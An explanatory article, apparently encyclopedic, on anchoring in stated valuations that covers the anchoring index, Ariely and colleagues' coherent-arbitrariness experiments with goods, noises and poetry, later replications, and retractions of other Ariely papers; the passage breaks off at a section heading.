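# Anchoring in the values that AI systems and their human raters put on unfamiliar outcomes and hypothetical harms

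## What are anchoring and stated valuation?

Anchoring is the tendency of a numerical judgement to shift towards a number seen beforehand. This number, called the anchor, may be irrelevant to the question. Psychologists have studied the effect for half a century, mostly with factual questions such as the length of a river. It matters whenever a person or an AI system has to put a number on something unfamiliar, such as when a person prices a harm they have never suffered or a language model scores how bad an outcome would be.

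Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the best-known demonstration of anchoring in 1974. They spun a wheel of fortune numbered from 0 to 100 in front of participants. The wheel stopped at 10 for one group and at 65 for another. Participants first said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then gave their own estimate. The median estimate was 25 percent in the group that saw 10 and 45 percent in the group that saw 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the gap.

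Most later experiments kept these two steps, a comparison with the anchor and then an open answer. *Anchoring effect*, a textbook chapter that adapts the experiment for the classroom, calls them the comparative and the absolute judgement. The comparison ensures that people attend to the anchor, but anchoring can occur without it. *Incorporating the Irrelevant* (Chapman and Johnson, 2000), a review of the early research, describes a study by Wilson and colleagues in which participants did sums with large numbers and then estimated how common cancer was. Their estimates rose after five pages of sums but not after one. When Wilson and colleagues asked people whether an anchor had influenced them, the vast majority said no, although they still showed the effect.

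### Putting a value on something

A stated valuation is the figure a rater gives for how good or bad something is, in money or another unit, whether or not anything depends on the answer. Willingness to pay is the most a rater says they would give up to get or avoid something. Willingness to accept is the least they say they would take to give up something good or put up with something bad. The two can differ for the same outcome, partly because a person's budget limits what she can pay but not what she can demand.

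The two-step procedure is easy to adapt to stated valuation. *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (Yoon, Fong and Dimoka, 2019) reproduces a form on which the participant circles yes or no to buying an item at the anchor price, then fills in below that the most she would be willing to pay.

A careless or tactical answer to such a question has no consequences for the person giving it, so economists often prefer an incentivised valuation, in which the answer has real consequences and the rules make the true figure the best answer. The usual method is the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure, published in 1964. Suppose a box of chocolates is worth $12 to a participant. She writes down a bid, and the experimenter then draws a price at random. If the price is below her bid, she buys the box at that price. Otherwise she keeps her money. Bidding $8 wouldn't reduce what she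 pays, because the draw sets the price, and she would miss out on the box if the price were $10. Bidding $16 could leave her paying $14 for the box. Her best bid is therefore $12, which is what the box is worth to her.

As Schilbach (2020) notes in *Malleability and inaccessibility of preferences*, the key point is that the price the participant pays does not depend on her bid. His lecture slides also show a version with a list of prices, where the participant marks "buy" or "not buy" beside each. Someone who would buy at $2 but not at $2.50 has a willingness to pay between the two. To measure willingness to accept, the experimenter draws an offer instead, and the participant takes it if it is at least her stated minimum.

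The procedure has two limits that matter for unfamiliar harms. First, it rewards people for reporting their value truthfully, which assumes that they have one. Schilbach's lecture presents evidence that people often do not know how much they like or dislike a thing and make up a preference when asked. The leading example is coherent arbitrariness, in which people's valuations are consistent with one another but an arbitrary number sets their overall level. Second, an experimenter can hand over chocolates or play an unpleasant noise but cannot make a city's ambulance service fail, so people who value harms of that kind almost always answer with nothing at stake.

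Yoon and colleagues point out that a valuation, unlike an estimate of fact, has no single correct answer; participants have only their own preferences to consult. They illustrate anchoring with an earlier experiment that asked one group whether the Mississippi is longer or shorter than 70 miles, and another whether it is longer or shorter than 2,000 miles, before asking both for its length. The median answers were 300 and 1,500 miles, respectively. Because the river is known to be 2,320 miles long, we can tell that both medians were too low and that the high-anchor group's was much closer.

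An experiment can still show that an anchor moved a valuation. If people are randomly assigned to see one of two numbers, the two groups should on average value the thing alike. If their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the anchor must have moved at least one group. The comparison doesn't show which group moved or how far. A third group that sees no anchor provides a baseline, though its answers can't be taken as the true value.

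### The anchoring index

Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, set out a standard way to measure the effect. A calibration group answers the questions first, without anchors. The experimenter takes the 15th and 85th percentiles of their answers as the low and high anchors, and shows one or the other to new participants. The anchoring index is then

index = (answer after high anchor − answer after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor).

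An index of 0 means that the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means that the answers moved one for one with them. In an invented example, raters price an hour without a vital service. They answer $260 after an anchor of $100, and $420 after an anchor of $900. The index is 160/800, or 0.20, so each extra dollar on the anchor added about 20 cents to the price.

Harms call for a second version. The price of a missed delivery and the price of a lost life differ by a factor of many thousands, and raters disagree by large factors even about one harm. Subtraction handles this badly. If anchors of 1,000 and 1,000,000 produce answers of 20,000 and 80,000, the ordinary index is only 0.06, although the anchor has made the same harm four times as expensive. The logarithmic index compares ratios instead:

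log index = ln(answer after high / answer after low) / ln(high anchor / low anchor).

This gives 0.20 for the large anchors. For the hour without a service it gives ln(420/260)/ln(900/100), about 0.22, so multiplying the anchor by nine multiplied the answer by about 1.6. *The Role of Context-Driven Response Bias on the Standard Anchoring Effect*, a thesis, also uses ratios, scoring people's errors in orders of magnitude. The logarithmic version cannot handle an answer of zero, and neither version can handle a rater who says that no sum would be enough.

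The choice of version can change how large an effect looks. Chapman and Johnson report a study in which Kahneman and Knetsch asked Toronto residents whether they would pay either $25 or $200 towards cleaning up lakes to maintain fish populations. Some of the residents then estimated what the average resident would contribute. The mean estimates were $14 and $36 respectively. The $22 difference is small compared with the $175 gap between the anchors, but the higher estimate is about 2.6 times the lower one.

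| Question | Kind of judgement | Anchors | Answers | Index | Log index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| African countries in the UN | Fact | 10 and 65 percent | 25 and 45 percent | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Length of the Mississippi | Fact | 70 and 2,000 miles | 300 and 1,500 miles | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| Average contribution to clean up lakes | Guess at what others would pay | $25 and $200 | $14 and $36 | 0.13 | 0.45 |
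| Hour without a vital service (invented) | Valuation of a harm | 100 and 900 | 260 and 420 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

Both versions depend on where the experimenter puts the anchors. Yoon and colleagues imagine a shopper who finds any price from $0 to $20 plausible for an item and sees an anchor of either $25 or $50. Both anchors are above her range, so she may give the same answer after each. The index would then be zero even if each anchor had raised her answer. Basing the anchors on a calibration group's answers guards against this, but for a harm that nobody has priced before, researchers have to run that group first.

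The index is also of little use for describing any one rater. In *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, Röseler, Weber and colleagues (2024) gathered 41 studies in which the same people answered several anchored questions. A person's susceptibility on one question hardly predicted their susceptibility on the next, with a mean correlation between items of about 0.13. Two of the four scores they compared cannot be used for valuations because they measure how far an answer moves from the anchor towards the true value.

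### Arbitrary and informative anchors

An arbitrary anchor carries no information about the thing judged. One example is the number from the wheel of fortune. Chapman and Johnson mention another, in which people considered a number made from their own phone number before estimating the year of Attila the Hun's defeat. An informative anchor is one that a sensible rater could treat as evidence. Chapman and Johnson give the example of an inherited antique chair. The owner can start from the price of a similar chair at a local dealer if she allows for the difference in condition, but the price of a chair with the designer's signature will mislead her if she forgets that hers has none.

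The same index therefore means different things in the two cases. Suppose a rater has a rough estimate and sees a colleague's independent, equally reliable one. The best combined estimate is halfway between them, so the right index is 0.5. If she sees a number from a spin of the wheel instead, the right index is zero. An earlier score shown to an LLM judge, a language model that scores text against written criteria, could be informative or arbitrary, depending on where it came from. With valuations, a colleague's figure may also be good evidence about how much damage a power cut does but poor evidence about how much the rater minds sitting in the dark.

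Raters sometimes treat an anchor as informative when experimenters consider it arbitrary. Many valuation studies use the last digits of participants' social security numbers as anchors. In two experiments that Yoon and colleagues cite, 34 percent and 15 percent of participants said they considered such a number informative. Anchoring is often stronger when people see a reason to take the anchor seriously. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of the published experiments, finds smaller effects, or none, when the anchor is a random number. An average over all anchoring experiments is therefore a poor guide to the effect of an arbitrary anchor.

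### Why people anchor

Psychologists have proposed four main explanations for anchoring. Tversky and Kahneman proposed insufficient adjustment, in which people start from the anchor, move towards a sensible answer and stop too early, perhaps at the first value that seems plausible. A second explanation is selective recall. Asking whether a harm is worth $900 brings to mind reasons it might be worth that much, and the rater is still thinking of them when naming a figure. The third is scale distortion, in which the anchor changes how large other numbers seem but not how the rater sees the harm. After thinking about 100, for example, a rater may feel that 400 is large. The fourth is inference from the question, in which people assume the number was mentioned for a reason and take it as a hint.

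None of the four explanations accounts for all the findings. Jacowitz and Kahneman's data are hard to explain by adjustment. Their low anchor sat at the 15th percentile of the calibration group's answers, so about 15 percent of new participants should have judged the true value to be lower than the anchor. Chapman and Johnson report that many more did. The anchor had therefore influenced people during the comparison, before they had a figure to adjust. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) tested another prediction of the model, that people in a hurry should stop adjusting sooner and stay closer to the anchor. Across four studies with 898 participants, time pressure did not have this effect. This evidence is limited, because two of the studies used unusual response formats in which the anchoring effect itself largely disappeared, and in one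 of the others the hurried group worked faster but did not report feeling more hurried. Röseler and colleagues would discard the current version of the model, but they still consider a better theory of adjustment the most promising approach.

Selective recall had good early support. Chapman and Johnson describe an experiment by Mussweiler and Strack on the average temperature in Germany. People were quicker to recognise words like "snow" after an anchor of 5°C, and words like "sun" after 20°C. But Röseler and colleagues regard this theory as falsified, citing work from 2019 and 2021. The Toronto study fits scale distortion better. Some of its participants estimated the percentage of residents who would pay $100, and gave 24 percent after the low anchor and 29 percent after the high one, a difference too small to count as an effect. If the anchor had changed their opinion of their neighbours'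 generosity, it should have affected these estimates too. However, a simple distortion of the metre scale would not explain another result from Strack and Mussweiler. When they asked for the height of the Brandenburg Gate, an anchor described as its width had much less influence than one described as its height, although both were in metres.

The dispute matters in practice for valuations. An anchor might lead a rater to answer 420 where she would have answered 260. If anchors work through recall, she now thinks the harm is worse. If they distort the scale, her view of the harm hasn't changed and she has only picked a different number for it, so the anchor might not affect her answer to a question that needs no number.

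More recently, *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) proposes that people avoid answers that feel extreme, and that an anchor makes answers far from it feel more extreme. Whatever the mechanism, anchors seem to have more effect when people are uncertain. Lee and Morewedge (2021) distinguish the width of the range of answers that a judge finds plausible from how far her answer falls short of the middle of that range, and Chapman and Johnson cite a study by Quattrone and colleagues that found larger effects for questions with a broad plausible range. Someone who has never gone without a vital service probably finds a very broad range of prices plausible for an hour without it. That would make such valuations easy to move, though most of the evidence for this comes from questions of fact.

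## Can an arbitrary number set the price of an unpleasant experience?

The best-known evidence that arbitrary numbers can change how people value things comes from *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), in which Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec reported six experiments with goods, noises and an unpleasant drink. Earlier studies had used anchors to change people's valuations of lotteries and public goods. Ariely and colleagues wanted to know whether an arbitrary number would still matter when people had just sampled what they were pricing and their answers had real consequences for them.

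### Bids for wine and keyboards

The first experiment used ordinary goods. In the opening class of a market research course at MIT's business school, 55 MBA students saw six items: two computer accessories, two bottles of wine, a design book and a box of Belgian chocolates. The items' average retail price was about $70, but the experimenters described each one briefly without mentioning its price. Students turned the last two digits of their social security numbers into a dollar amount and said whether they would buy each item for that amount. They then stated the most they would pay for it. Either answer could lead to a real purchase, because a random device chose which one counted. If it chose the stated maximum, the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure determined whether the student bought the item and at what price.

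The table gives the average willingness to pay, with the students divided into fifths by the size of their two digits.

| Digits | Trackball | Keyboard | Average wine | Rare wine | Design book | Chocolates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | $8.64 | $16.09 | $8.64 | $11.73 | $12.82 | $9.55 |
| Second | $11.82 | $26.82 | $14.45 | $22.45 | $16.18 | $10.64 |
| Third | $13.45 | $29.27 | $12.55 | $18.09 | $15.82 | $12.45 |
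| Fourth | $21.18 | $34.55 | $15.45 | $24.55 | $19.27 | $13.27 |
| Highest fifth | $26.18 | $55.64 | $27.91 | $37.55 | $30.00 | $20.64 |

Students with above-median digits bid between 57 and 107 percent more than the rest, depending on the item. If the digits were spread evenly, the average anchor was about $10 in the lowest fifth and $90 in the highest, so the anchoring index was roughly 0.14 for the chocolates and 0.49 for the keyboard.

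These figures look more dramatic than they should, because each fifth contains only eleven students. For every item except the trackball, at least half of the rise comes in the highest fifth, and for three items the middle group bid less than the group below it. The correlations between digits and bids, which use all 55 students, run from 0.32 to 0.52, so the digits account for between about a tenth and a quarter of the variation in bids. That is still a lot for a number unrelated to what the items are worth.

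The vast majority of students still bid more for the keyboard than for the trackball, and more for the rare wine than for the average one. Ariely and colleagues call this combination of arbitrary price levels and consistent ordering coherent arbitrariness. They explain it with a student who has a range of acceptable prices for a bottle rather than a single price. Suppose her range is $5 to $30 for the average wine and $10 to $50 for the rare one, and her number ends in 25, so she is asked whether she would pay $25 for the average wine. She would refuse it at $60 and take it at $3, but $25 falls inside her range, so her tastes don't determine her answer. If she says yes, she must also value the rare wine at more than $25. To stay consistent when she states her maximum for each, she has to give two figures above $25, with the rare wine higher.

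On this account, a valuation is easily changed until the first decision and fairly fixed afterwards, a process the authors call imprinting. They don't commit to a theory of how the anchor affects the first answer. They argue that sensible responses to changes in price or quality are weak evidence of settled tastes, citing Gary Becker's 1962 argument that even consumers who chose at random within their budgets would buy less of a good when its price rose.

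### Why a noise is a better test than a bottle

A less surprising possible explanation for the wine result is that the digits raised students' guesses about the shop price without changing how much they expected to enjoy the wine. They hadn't tasted it and may not have known what it cost in a shop. A sensible buyer won't bid much above the shop price, so the students' bids would depend partly on this factual guess. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2005) acknowledge in *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value* that students may have been unsure what the goods were worth, to themselves or for resale.

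An unpleasant noise has no market price, and nobody can resell it. Participants can hear it before they price it, so they know what they are agreeing to. The researchers also chose it because the plausible payments, from a few cents to several dollars, are similar to everyday spending. Earlier research had also found that people's reactions to annoying sounds change little with repetition, so an experimenter can pay someone to hear the same noise several times.

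In the first of these experiments, 132 people at MIT, mostly students, listened through headphones to 30 seconds of a high-pitched scream, similar to a broadcast warning signal. One group considered whether, hypothetically, they would hear it again for 10 cents. Another considered 50 cents, and a third saw no anchor. All of them then stated the lowest payment they would accept to hear the sound for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. They went through the three durations in order three times, giving nine answers in total. After each answer, the computer asked whether they would accept 5 cents less or 5 cents more, as a check. It then drew a price between 5 cents and $1 to determine whether they heard the sound, using the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure. Everyone had seen the same distribution of possible prices beforehand.

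The average demand was 59.6 cents after the high anchor, 39.8 cents after the low one and 43.9 cents with no anchor, which gives an anchoring index of 0.49. Only the high anchor had a clear effect compared with no anchor, as the difference between the low-anchor and unanchored groups was well within chance. Participants in the high-anchor group heard 2.8 sounds on average and earned $1.53, while those in the low-anchor group heard 4.5 and earned $2.16.

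People in every group asked for more money to hear longer sounds. The average demand rose from 28 cents for 10 seconds to 49 cents for 30 seconds and 66 cents for a minute. People who had seen the 50-cent anchor wanted more for every sound, but the ratios between their prices for different durations did not differ significantly from those in the other groups.

### Could the anchor have been a hint?

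Ariely and colleagues argue that this pattern is not a rational response to information, that experience doesn't reduce it, that markets don't necessarily reduce it, and that it extends beyond money.

The first claim needs defending because the experimenters chose the 10 or 50 cents, and a participant might have taken the sum as a sign that the sound carried some small risk to her hearing. The next experiment therefore took the anchor from the participant's social security number. Ninety MIT students turned three digits into a price, so that 678 became $6.78, and considered whether they would listen to the sound for 300 seconds for that amount. The experimenters also made the sounds ten times as long, at 100, 300 and 600 seconds, and raised the payments to match. Students with below-median numbers asked for $3.55 on average, and those with above-median numbers asked for $5.76.

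The 2003 paper says the anchors came from the first three digits of social security numbers, while the 2005 paper says the last three. The first three would make a poor random draw, since at that time they depended on where the number was issued. But the anchors ran up to 997 and social security numbers do not begin with a 9, so the 2005 account is probably right.

In the same experiment, the length of a sound had little effect on what students asked for the first one they priced. Half the students went from the shortest sound to the longest, and the other half went from the longest to the shortest. For their first sound, students who started with 100 seconds wanted $3.78 and those who started with 600 seconds wanted $5.16, a small gap for a sixfold difference in length. Each group then adjusted from its own starting point. By the last sound, the students who had worked upwards wanted $7.15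 for 600 seconds, and those who had worked downwards wanted $2.01 for 100 seconds. The students working upwards had also wanted $5.56 for 300 seconds, more than the $5.16 the other group had wanted for 600.

Another experiment tested the idea of a hint more directly by giving each person three anchors. Forty-four students heard three different 30-second noises, all about equally unpleasant. Before pricing each noise, they considered a hypothetical payment, which rose from 10 to 50 to 90 cents for some students and fell from 90 to 50 to 10 for the others.

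| Noise | Rising anchors | Average demand | Falling anchors | Average demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10¢ | 33.5¢ | 90¢ | 72.8¢ |
| Second | 50¢ | 43.5¢ | 50¢ | 63.2¢ |
| Third | 90¢ | 45.3¢ | 10¢ | 63.1¢ |

By the third noise, both groups had seen the same three numbers. If people had treated the numbers as equally good evidence about annoying noises in general, the two groups should have asked for the same price. If they had treated each number as evidence about the noise it came with, the group that had just seen 90 cents should have asked for more. That group asked for less, in line with its first anchor. This is good evidence against a purely informational explanation, and it fits imprinting reasonably well. But the gap between the groups halved between the first noise and the second, which suggests that the first answer didn't completely fix the price.

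The students' answers to the hypothetical questions are consistent with this. At the first noise, 55 percent said they would listen for 10 cents and 73 percent for 90 cents, a difference that could be due to chance in a sample this small. At the third noise, the figures were 41 and 82 percent. The students had become more sensitive to the size of the payment, as we would expect if they had settled on a price of their own in the meantime.

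### Experience and markets

The claim about experience relies mainly on the nine rounds of the first sound experiment. Average demands fell after the first three rounds, but they fell in all the groups. Several tests, including a comparison of the first and last rounds and a separate trend for each participant, showed no sign that the groups were converging.

Participants may have had little experience with the sound. The whole session lasted about 25 minutes, and people who demanded a high price usually didn't hear the sound, so those with the most to learn had the fewest chances to learn. The result shows that a sample and a few repetitions are not enough to remove the effect of an anchor, but we can't infer from it what would happen with someone who has lived with a noise for years.

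In a market test, 53 students bid against one another in groups of six to eight. Each group considered a hypothetical payment of either 10 cents or $1 and then took part in nine auctions. The three lowest bidders heard the sound and received the fourth-lowest bid as payment. Average bids for 10, 30 and 60 seconds of the sound were 24, 38 and 67 cents after the 10-cent anchor, and 47 cents, $1.32 and $2.11 after the $1 anchor.

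The market did not remove the anchor's effect, though economists might expect it to, since a bidder who asks too much loses the sale and sees what others will accept. In seven of the eight groups, the spread of bids narrowed over the nine rounds, while the average bids of the low-anchor and high-anchor groups stayed apart. The experimenters wrote every bid on a board, so participants could learn from one another, but everyone in the room had started from the same anchor.

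This supports the cautious wording of the claim, that markets don't *necessarily* help. No market mixed bidders who had seen 10 cents with bidders who had seen $1, which would have been a fairer test of whether trade can remove an arbitrary influence. The main comparison also counts 53 bidders as separate cases, although bidders in the same room watched each other's bids and there were only eight independent markets.

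### Prices that aren't in money

The last experiment tested whether the pattern depends on money. At Berkeley, 59 people tasted a mixture of equal parts Gatorade and vinegar and heard a sample of the sound. They considered whether they would rather drink a medium-sized cup of the mixture or listen to the sound, which would last one minute for half of them and three minutes for the other half. They then made a series of choices between a drink of one, two or four ounces and a sound of 10 seconds, 20 seconds and so on up to eight minutes, knowing they would have to go through with one of the choices.

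People who had considered one minute preferred the sound to the drink up to an average of 82 seconds, while those who had considered three minutes preferred it up to 162 seconds. Both groups would tolerate more noise to avoid a larger drink, so their answers were coherent as well as arbitrary.

In the next table, the auction figures are simple averages over the three durations, and the multiple-anchor experiment appears only with its first noise.

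| Experiment | Unit | Anchors | Average answers | Index | Log index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, individual pricing | Money | 10¢ and 50¢ | 39.8¢ and 59.6¢ | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Sound, auction | Money | 10¢ and $1 | 43¢ and $1.30 | 0.97 | 0.48 |
| First of three noises | Money | 10¢ and 90¢ | 33.5¢ and 72.8¢ | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| Sound against drink | Time | 60 and 180 seconds | 82 and 162 seconds | 0.67 | 0.62 |

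The auction index is by far the largest of the money results, but that doesn't show that the market caused the difference. Bids in the auction had no ceiling, whereas in individual pricing anyone who demanded more than $1 did not hear the sound, and the researchers counted all such demands as 101 cents.

The anchor had no detectable effect in two further checks, which may be the most useful results for anyone who wants to value harms. After pricing the long sounds, the 90 students ranked them among ten other annoyances. On average, they ranked 300 seconds of the sound second, behind just missing a bus and ahead of an hour-long blackout and a blood test. Their anchors had raised or lowered the price they asked but had no detectable effect on how they ranked the sound. In the experiment with three anchors, the students also felt a vise tighten on one finger until it hurt, and chose between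 30 seconds of that and 30 seconds of noise. Of those who had started from 10 cents, 72 percent chose the noise, compared with 64 percent of those who had started from 90 cents. With 44 students, that difference is roughly two people.

These results suggest that an anchor moves answers given in its own unit, such as cents or minutes, but may not change how bad people think the noise is compared with other things. That would fit the scale-distortion theory of anchoring. But a study of 44 people could easily miss a moderate effect on choices, and a ranking of eleven items is a coarse measure. Ariely and colleagues cautiously draw a similar conclusion, that the consistency people impose on their own choices may be narrow.

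### A chore or a treat?

All the noises were clearly unpleasant, so the anchors could affect only how much people wanted to be paid. The 2005 paper is about whether people always know if an experience is pleasant or unpleasant. Its title refers to the scene in Mark Twain's novel where Tom Sawyer has to whitewash a fence and persuades his friends to pay him for a turn.

In the first experiment, 146 Berkeley undergraduates learned that their professor, Ariely, would give a 15-minute reading from Walt Whitman's *Leaves of Grass*. Half were asked whether they would pay $2 to attend, and 3 percent said yes. The others were asked whether they would attend if he paid them $2, and 59 percent said yes. All of them were then told that the reading would be free. Of those asked about paying, 35 percent wanted to know the time and place, compared with 8 percent of those asked about being paid.

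In a second experiment, with 164 MIT students, one group was asked about paying $10 for a ten-minute poetry reading and the other about being paid $10 to listen to it. The first group was on average willing to pay for shorter readings, while the second wanted to be paid. Both groups named larger sums for longer readings. One weakness is that the second group was then asked for the least it would accept, a wording that already treats the reading as a chore.

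The third experiment dealt with this. Another MIT class heard a minute of the poetry first. Students whose social security number ended in an odd digit then considered whether they would attend if they were paid that many dollars, and those with an even digit considered whether they would pay that many. Both questions were on the same sheet, so everyone could see that chance had decided which one they answered. They all then filled in the same list, which ran from being paid $10 to paying $10. Of the students who had considered paying, 49 percent would attend for free, compared with 9 percent of those who had considered being paid.

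The sign of the value therefore changed for many students, but both groups in the third experiment still wanted compensation on average, $1.13 in one and $4.46 in the other. Simple consistency can't explain the gap, because a student who would accept $5 to attend could also attend for nothing without contradiction. Ariely and colleagues think the question led students to see the reading as good or bad, and that their later answers followed from that.

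Once the analysis controlled for whether the digit was odd or even, its size had no effect on the valuations. Students who considered a payment of $9 did not, on the whole, value the reading differently from those who considered $1. The wording of the question had a large effect, but the arbitrary number in it did not, at least among these 81 students and within a range of ten dollars.

### Outcomes that nobody has sampled

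None of these experiments compared people who had sampled an experience with people who could only imagine it, so any conclusion about outcomes a rater has never experienced, such as a week without running water, is an inference from the results.

People who had heard the noise a moment earlier still based their price on an arbitrary number. Someone who can only imagine the outcome should be even easier to influence, because more anchors will fall within the range of prices she finds acceptable. Ariely and colleagues expect valuations to be more arbitrary when an experience is more ambiguous. They say they chose poetry because it is somewhat ambiguous, and that marriage, emigration and other mixed experiences are probably even harder to assess.

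The poetry experiments offer the closest comparison between people who had a sample of the experience and people who didn't, and they don't support the idea that anchoring is worse without one. The gap in willingness to attend for free was 27 percentage points among the Berkeley students, who had heard nothing, and 40 points in the MIT class that had heard a minute of the reading. The settings differed too much for this comparison to prove anything.

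The other reason is that unfamiliar outcomes aren't always ambiguous. The range account implies that an anchor has little effect when it falls outside what a person would accept. Few people have lost a hand, but almost everyone would refuse to sell one for $50, and considering that offer might not change the price they asked for. Ariely and colleagues accept that some experiences are clearly good or bad. The inference is therefore strongest for harms that people agree are bad but have no idea how to price, and it applies more to the prices they set than to how they would rank the harms.

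### Corrections to the record

The EconPapers entry for *Coherent Arbitrariness*, the 2003 paper by Ariely and colleagues, listed no correction when it was last updated in July 2025. Corrections are worth checking for because two journals have retracted other papers by Ariely. *Psychological Science* retracted a 2002 paper on deadlines, which he wrote with Klaus Wertenbroch, in September 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke’s Dan Ariely retracted*. The article does not list *Coherent Arbitrariness* among the other affected papers, which are a 2012 paper on dishonesty that was retracted earlier and papers from 2004 and 2008 that received expressions of concern.

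The 2026 retraction followed a failed replication and two posts on Data Colada, a blog that examines research data. In *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)* (2026), Uri, Joe and Leif found that 18 of the 20 participants in one condition had exactly the same scores on all three tasks as another participant. In *Artificial Deadlines (Part 2)* (2026), they found 13 altered grades in the other main study. They concluded that someone had tampered with the data in both studies. Ariely wrote in *An Update* (2026) that the records he still has are not enough to answer the questions raised. According to Retraction Watch, he has since said that the data can't be trusted and that he isn't sure how this happened.

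The posts do not discuss the 2003 experiments, and problems in one dataset don't show that another is false. But those problems are a good reason to give more weight to experiments by other teams, only some of which have reproduced the anchoring of valuations.

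## Does the effect survive replication?

Several teams have repeated the 2003 experiments on goods and sounds. Some found effects nearly as large as the originals, while others found no effect, even though they used almost the same form and the same kinds of goods.

### Goods and lotteries at UCLA

Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, reported four experiments with UCLA students. Each student pressed a key to generate a random number from 0 to 99 and copied it six times onto an answer sheet. They then said whether they would trade each of six items at that price, and stated their own price for each. The items included a cordless keyboard, a financial calculator and chocolates. In each session, the experimenters carried out one answer from each of three randomly chosen students for real.

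In the first experiment, 79 students stated the lowest price at which they would sell each item. The correlations between the random numbers and the prices ranged from −0.11 to 0.21, compared with 0.32 to 0.52 in the original study. Only the correlation for the calculator was statistically significant. In the second experiment, 78 other students stated the most they would pay, and no item showed a significant effect. Two of the six correlations printed for the second experiment are identical to two from the first, which looks like a copying error. However, Yoon and colleagues later reanalysed the data and also estimated the effect at about zero.

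The MIT students in the original study had heard a lecture on the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure, so Fudenberg and colleagues had explained it to their own participants. A third experiment, with 79 usable answers, left the explanation out. The correlations were still low, between 0.00 and 0.20.

In the last experiment, 108 UCLA students priced six lotteries, such as a 50 percent chance of $100. The correlations between anchor and price ranged from −0.08 to 0.08. Chapman and Johnson had earlier found a correlation of 0.45 for a hypothetical lottery, but their lottery had awkward odds and prizes (a 17 percent chance of $287, otherwise $18.50), and they used social security numbers as anchors. Some UCLA students may have manipulated their anchors, since a higher number could earn a seller more money. One student complained that others had changed their numbers by pressing the key repeatedly,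 and 34 of the 108 wrote down a number of 80 or more, when we would expect about 22 by chance. Leaving out the most suspicious cases did not change the result.

Fudenberg and colleagues saw a sign of a real but small anchoring effect in their two experiments on selling goods. For every item in both experiments, students with numbers in the highest fifth asked for more than those in the lowest fifth. This is weaker evidence than twelve separate results would be, because the same students priced all six items in each experiment.

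### Unpleasant experiences again

Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014) repeated the first of the 2003 sound experiments with 116 people. *On the effect of anchoring on valuations* (Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof, 2019) reports that the high-anchor group asked for 29 percent more than the low-anchor group, compared with 50 percent more in the original experiment. The new difference was not statistically significant. Its effect size (Hedges' g) was 0.22, meaning that the two groups' averages differed by 0.22 standard deviations of the answers.

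The result is less clear than a failed replication, which is how it is often described. If the 116 people formed two equal groups, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.14 to 0.59. That range includes a moderate effect but excludes one as large as those in the 2003 sound experiments, which Ioannidis and colleagues put at more than 1.

Tufano had also used an anchor in an earlier experiment, in which 134 people priced a bad-tasting drink. The high-anchor group asked for only 5 percent more, an effect size of 0.06. These two experiments are more relevant to unfamiliar harms than the keyboard experiments, because few people have ever had to price an unpleasant sound or drink.

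### Trying to explain the conflict

In 2010, Bergman and colleagues repeated the original experiment on goods with 116 Swedish students and found significant anchoring for five of six items. Like the original, their study used social security numbers as anchors, while Fudenberg and colleagues used random numbers generated by a computer. They also ran their UCLA experiments in a laboratory, whereas the original took place in a class. Yoon and colleagues tested whether these differences explained the conflicting results.

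Their first experiment had 116 participants, some from marketing classes and some recruited by email. Within each group, some used the last two digits of their social security number as the anchor and others used a card drawn from a deck numbered 0 to 99. All then bid for six items under the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure. Each extra dollar on the anchor raised the average bid by 19 cents, with no significant difference between digits and cards or between class and email recruits.

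In the second experiment, one marketing class heard that the task was a lesson in measuring demand, and another heard that it was an experiment. Across the 82 students, each extra dollar on the anchor raised bids by about 23 cents. The cover story made no detectable difference, but the study was too small to rule out a large one.

To test whether the effect came from copying one number six times, the third experiment gave each of 216 students a different anchor for every item. It also asked some of them to recall what they had paid for similar things. The effect was 26 cents per dollar, and recalling past prices did not significantly reduce it.

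Yoon and colleagues concluded that anchoring of valuations is robust to changes in procedure, though generally weaker than in 2003. When they combined item-level results from their own and earlier experiments, the average correlation was 0.27. They could not explain why the UCLA experiment had found no effect, since the difference was larger than expected by chance and none of the procedures they varied accounted for it.

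### A die and a bottle of wine

Ioannidis and colleagues ran a larger, preregistered test with 316 students in Amsterdam. Each student rolled a ten-sided die twice in front of the experimenter to set a price, so a 6 and then a 4 gave €6.40. The student said whether they would sell a bottle of wine for that amount, then stated their lowest selling price under the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure.

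The researchers also did not tell the Amsterdam students the highest price that could be randomly drawn, to avoid introducing a second anchor. Bohm, Lindén and Sonnegård had found in 1997 that sellers ask for more when they know that the drawn price could be unrealistically high.

Students with below-median anchors asked for €5.79 on average, and those with above-median anchors asked for €6.07. Each extra euro on the anchor added about 2 cents to the asking price, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −10 to 14 cents. Even the top of this interval is below the 19 to 26 cents that Yoon and colleagues found, although their participants were buying rather than selling. The sample was large enough that chance is unlikely to explain the smaller effect.

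The students then traded wine in pairs or in groups of eight, with everyone's bids and asking prices visible. Ioannidis and colleagues had planned to test whether a market would gradually eliminate the anchor's effect, but the anchor had no effect to begin with. Trading did change the students' valuations. When they stated their selling prices again, the average distance from the group's original average had fallen from €2.06 to €1.64. For every extra euro in the prices a student had seen from others, her new price was about 34 cents higher, after allowing for what she had asked for before.

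So the same students who ignored the die were influenced by each other's bids. They may have used those bids as a clue to what the wine costs in the shops, which would be sensible, or they may simply have wanted to conform. The experiment can't distinguish between the two.

### The price of a similar product

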